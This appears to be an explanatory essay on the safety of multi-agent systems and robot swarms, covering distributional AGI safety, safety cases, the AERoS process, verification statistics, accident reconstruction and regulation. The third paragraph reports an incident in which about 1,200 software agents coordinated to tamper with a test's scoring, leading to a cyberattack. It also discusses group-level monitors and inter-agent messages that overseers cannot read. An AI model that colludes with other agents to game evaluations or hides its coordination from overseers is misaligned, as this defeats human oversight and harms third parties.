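In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI safety research has focused too much on single systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do any task people routinely do. The researchers think a group of more limited agents could reach that level first by dividing up the work, and that people might not notice straight away. They propose controlled markets in which agents have verified identities, keep permanent records and stop automatically when activity becomes dangerous. They also want developers to make each agent safe on its own.

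One objection to studying groups is that researchers should first solve the simpler problem of making a single advanced system safe. Hammond and colleagues, who also want more work on groups, acknowledge that this problem is far from solved. They also expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, which is another reason to give work on groups lower priority. The proposed remedies may also be hard to apply. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the number of interactions could overwhelm human overseers, and fines or deposits would have little effect on robots that all belong to one owner.

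Making each agent safe does not make the group safe, so researchers have developed group-level monitors for swarms. Software agents have also caused harm together outside planned experiments. Passaro and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The case for testing robots in groups therefore holds whether or not general intelligence first appears in a group.

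Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group could be easier to govern than one powerful system, because people can regulate the exchanges between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This advantage depends on whether people can read the exchanges. The EgoSwarm robots send one another lists of 128 numbers that have no plain-language meaning, and the CHORUS robots send one another nothing. Someone overseeing either team would have to judge its coordination mainly from how the robots move.

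## What evidence should a swarm need before it works near people?

In many industries, developers support the decision to put a system into use with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "These robots will not block the fire exit while they run a cloakroom for 500 guests." The engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, a calculation or a proof. They also state their assumptions, such as that the floor is dry. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then look for a weak claim or a missing test.

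Developers usually produce the evidence by following the *V-model*. They write requirements for the whole system, divide these among its components, and design and build each component. They test in the opposite order, from single components up to the whole system. For example, if a lift must never move with its doors open, engineers can assign that requirement to a door sensor, a brake and the circuit between them, and test all three.

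In a swarm, hazardous behaviour may come from how the robots interact rather than from any one robot. Suppose each robot waits whenever another is in its way. Three robots meet in front of a fire exit and block it because each is waiting for the others. Testing each robot separately would not reveal this problem. For this reason, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, consider the V-model unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour.

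Some group requirements can still be turned into limits on single robots. If no robot may enter the area in front of the exit, the group cannot block it, and engineers can test that limit one robot at a time. A requirement that fewer than a tenth of the robots stand still at once is harder to convert, because whether one robot may stop depends on how many others already have. Forbidding every robot to stop would satisfy the requirement but endanger people. It therefore makes sense to convert as many group requirements as possible and focus group tests on the rest.

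### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

AERoS is a six-stage process for building a swarm's safety case. Engineers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted the process from guidance on machine learning and illustrated it with a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Example from the cloakroom |
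|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the robots and their surroundings, and list the hazards of the whole swarm | Robots block an important route |
| 2. Requirements | Turn each hazard into a measurable limit | Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area at any time |
| 3. Data | Decide what the robots may sense and share, and what the tests must cover | Robots exchange data only within 5 metres; simulations include failed radios and sloping floors |
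| 4. Behaviour | Write the local rule, or have a computer search for one, and test whether it does the job | A lower top speed prevents hard collisions |
| 5. Verification | Check the rule against every safety requirement | Model checking for time spent stationary; simulated or physical tests for faulty wheels |
| 6. Deployment | Install the rule on the real robots and record where they behave differently | A trial in a storage area away from emergency routes, with a way to shut down the whole swarm |

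After each stage, the engineers add their results to a diagram that links claims to evidence. Together, the diagrams make up the safety case.

For the blocked route, a robot counts as stationary after more than 10 seconds without moving. The 10% limit applies to the group, but each robot outside the delivery area must also move at least once every 100 seconds. If half of the robots lose the motors on half their wheels, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10% or more. Testing for this would probably have exposed the weakness of the e-puck swarm, which two robots could stop if they were unable to move but kept signalling. As evidence that the requirements were suitable, Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review them and tried them in a simulated laboratory measuring 4 by 4 metres.

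Some of the example limits need more work before anyone uses them. The swarm must have fewer than one hard collision in a day without faults, which means none. If a tenth of the robots lose communication, hard collisions must increase by less than 0.1%. Even if the normal rate were one a day, that limit would allow at most one extra collision in about three years, far too few for a test to detect.

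Another example limit requires the swarm as a whole to come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. If handing over a jacket counts as one of those times, the robots could return about 32 jackets an hour. Fifty guests would wait up to an hour and a half, and 10,000 guests would need nearly 13 days.

Robots must also stay below 0.25 metres per second when they are within 3 metres of a guest. This limit is easier to test because it applies to each robot separately, but the robot has to detect the guest. The speed limit was the only requirement that the researchers did not check in simulation. The requirements assume that people carry devices that transmit their location, so robots in a cloakroom might not detect a guest who had handed in a jacket with the device in its pocket.

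*AERoS* does not yet include an example worked through all six stages, and it does not cover robots that learn.

### Checking one fire exit in several ways

In a follow-up paper, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked whether the cloakroom robots would keep a fire exit clear. Five robots fetched three jacket carriers in a room 3.7 metres square. No robot was allowed in the 0.85 by 1.85 metre red zone in front of the exit, and no more than one was allowed in the amber zone around it.

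The researchers used a simple simulator, a second simulator with realistic physics, and real robots that ran the same code as those in the second simulator. They also built mathematical models from the data of both simulators and searched them with the model checker PRISM. Every method showed that the robots broke the rule, but the methods disagreed about how often:

| Method | Runs of 200 seconds | Share of the time with a robot in the red zone |
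|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 1,000 | 7% |
| Detailed simulator | 10 | 23% |
| Real robots | 5 | 37% |

The 7% comes from a model of the averaged runs, so the comparison is rough. The gap between the detailed simulator and the real robots was even larger in the amber zone, which held more than one robot for 11 seconds per run in simulation and 44 seconds in reality. The real figures come from only five trials, and the cameras failed to track the robots for 10% to 21% of the time, for example when one was underneath a carrier. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the simulator made the robots look safer than they were on every measure.

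The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it first appears. The mathematical models used the simulators' data, so they would repeat the simulators' errors. The violation was also predictable, because the robots wandered at random and had no way to detect the exit. The red zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were scattered at random, the probability that at least one was in the zone would be

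$$1 - (1 - 0.115)^5 \approx 0.46$$

which is not far from the 37% measured. This hazard hardly needed interaction between the robots.

Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming each robot to avoid it. Repeating the comparison after that change would be a harder test, because violations would be rare and a simulator could easily miss them. A test with more robots would also be useful, because the 10% limit on stationary robots allows none in a group of five but four in a group of fifty. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of how engineers check such systems, lists cross-checking beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem for teams of people and robots.

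### Is a "dependable swarm" a contradiction?

In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue that a swarm should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems. They were responding to some engineers' early doubts that a swarm could ever be safe enough for critical work, since the group's behaviour isn't written into any part of the system and so seems impossible to inspect. A swarm's robots are simple, which makes it easier to work out what each fault would do, and there are enough of them that the group can lose a few.

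They also argued that a design error in the swarm as a whole can only be an error in the specification of the group's behaviour, such as two contradictory requirements or a missing condition. Engineers could look for both kinds of error by writing the specification in temporal logic.

The reply resolves the alleged contradiction, because engineers can state and test a requirement for a group even if it isn't written into any single robot. But it doesn't account for mistakes in choosing the local rule. The alpha algorithm had a clear specification and every robot followed its rule correctly, yet a swarm of three could still permanently lose a robot.

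Nobody has yet tested the argument commercially. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) knew of no commercial swarm in operation when they wrote *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*.

### Why testing is not enough

Even the cloakroom's limit on hard collisions takes a long time to demonstrate. After 300 days without a hard collision, an engineer could be 95% confident only that they happen on fewer than about 1% of days.

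Aviation targets are far stricter. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a search-and-rescue swarm. An uncontrolled crash of one drone must happen less than once in 10 million flight hours, and a collision involving several drones less than once in a billion hours. To demonstrate the crash target by testing alone, a hundred drones would have to fly day and night for about 34 years without a crash.

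The case must therefore depend partly on the design. Giacomossi and colleagues propose a monitor on separate hardware in each drone, which can limit the drone's speed, send it home or make it land. The monitor also reports whether the drone's motors, navigation and radio are normal, degraded or failed, so that other drones can take over its tasks. Because the monitor limits what the drone's planning software can do, that software can be complex and hard to predict. They calculate that the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of the faults that threaten flight.

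The figures depend heavily on the assumption that each drone's two navigation channels fail independently. Each channel may fail once in 10,000 hours, so if the failures are independent, both channels fail together about once in 100 million hours. But if only one failure in a thousand had a cause common to both channels, those shared failures alone would use up the whole crash allowance.

Monitors that work correctly could also create a group hazard. In this design, a drone must land if its satellite positioning gets too poor. If one disturbance affected the whole swarm, every drone could come down at once, much as in the operator's account of Sydney. The safety case would need a separate claim about where they would all land. The design is still only on paper, with no hardware or flight tests.

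Tests and calculations will not remove every doubt, so a swarm should begin where a failure would harm few people. Winfield, Swana and colleagues propose a probationary period under a governance board that includes community representatives and independent experts. The board could see the swarm's data directly and order changes to how the swarm operates. The operator should repeat the group tests before adding robots.

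### Reconstructing what a swarm did

Evidence is easier to collect from a centrally controlled fleet than from a swarm. The controller can keep one log of the reports it received, the orders it gave and its software version. Investigators can rerun that version on the same reports to see why it gave an order, and a regulator has one planning program to certify. But the robots still have their own braking and motor software, and the log covers only what reached the controller, which may be out of date, as it was for the OFFSET commanders.

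In a swarm, this information is spread across the robots. Winfield, Swana and colleagues recommend recording each robot's battery level, sensor readings, motor commands and behaviour, along with the positions of the whole group and anything the operators did. They found no research on investigating swarm accidents in particular, but investigators could proceed like this:

1. Copy every log they can recover, and note the software version on each robot.
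2. Put all the logs on one timeline.
3. Match the messages sent with the messages received, to establish what each robot had to go on.
4. Run each robot's program again on its recorded inputs. If the result differs from what the robot did, that robot probably malfunctioned.
5. If every robot followed its program, simulate the accident with one input or rule changed at a time, to find out which changes prevent it.

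The timeline needs care, because a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is 1.7 seconds out after a day. The robots' messages can correct this. Suppose robot A sends a message at time $t_1$ on its own clock, and B receives it at $t_2$ on B's clock. B replies at $t_3$, and the reply reaches A at $t_4$. If messages take equally long in both directions, B's clock is ahead of A's by

$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

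With times of 100.00, 103.15, 103.20 and 100.25 seconds, B's clock is 3.05 seconds ahead.

The robots also have to record any random choices. The alpha algorithm turns a robot in a random direction, so investigators could not reproduce the turn without the random number the robot used. If a robot is missing, its neighbours' logs may still contain its messages. A blockchain like the one Strobel and colleagues tested would also preserve a missing robot's entries, but it adds them too slowly for investigators to use them to explain a collision.

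According to *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*, a paper in *Drones*, the European information-security rules for aviation do not currently require tamper-proof records of AI decisions.

### Who answers for harm when every robot worked?

Investigators can't blame a swarm's failure on a broken part if every robot followed its program. Winfield, Swana and colleagues imagine courier robots from different neighbourhoods that pass parcels to one another. The robots might gather at a hospital entrance and block it, and each owner could show that its own robot had worked correctly. The researchers propose marking every robot with its owner and contact details. This would help a passer-by reach someone, but would not settle who is responsible for what the robots did together.

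A safety case can help trace responsibility because it records who accepted which claim. If nobody had listed the blocked entrance as a hazard, the developer would have to explain why. If the developer had tested twenty robots and the operator sent out fifty, the operator would have to explain the larger number. Courts might divide the blame differently, but they would have a record of the decisions.

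This works only if someone has accepted responsibility for the whole group, which is straightforward when the group has one owner. A city could refuse to permit the couriers until one organisation accepted responsibility for the robots' combined behaviour, including that of robots it did not own.

### Rules for one machine or one pilot

According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the international standards for service robots (such as ISO 13482) and industrial robots (such as ISO 10218) cover the safety of individual robots but not hazards that emerge from a swarm. The British ethics guidance BS 8611 is easier to adapt. Winfield, Swana and colleagues apply its risk assessment to swarms, adding a set of risks for the group. They also expect the EU's AI Act to cover robot swarms and to class some as high-risk.

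Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, nobody may pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. DroneXL reported in March 2026 that several police departments had received waivers for one pilot to fly up to four drones. The waivers' conditions were not public, so outsiders could not judge what evidence the FAA had accepted.

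Replacing the rule on the number of drones would still leave the problem of communicating with air traffic controllers. A working group convened by NASA pointed out that controllers mainly talk to remote pilots by voice, which becomes difficult when a few people supervise many aircraft.

A broader US rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed it in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Much of the debate has been about whether drones or crewed aircraft must give way, which is a different problem from preventing collisions within a swarm.

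The most direct guidance for groups is the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) from JARUS, an international body of aviation authorities. It covers operations with one or several drones, and European regulators have adopted it into their guidance. For drones that fly in relation to one another, as in light shows, SORA recommends examining common-mode failures and working with the authority to adapt the assessment. It leaves collisions between drones to a future version, but operators of several drones should already have a plan to keep them apart.

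JARUS also sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million hours. For a large group, the target's strictness depends on whether the hours are counted for each drone or for the whole operation. If a show used 500 drones and each just met the target, there could be one death in every 2,000 hours of shows.
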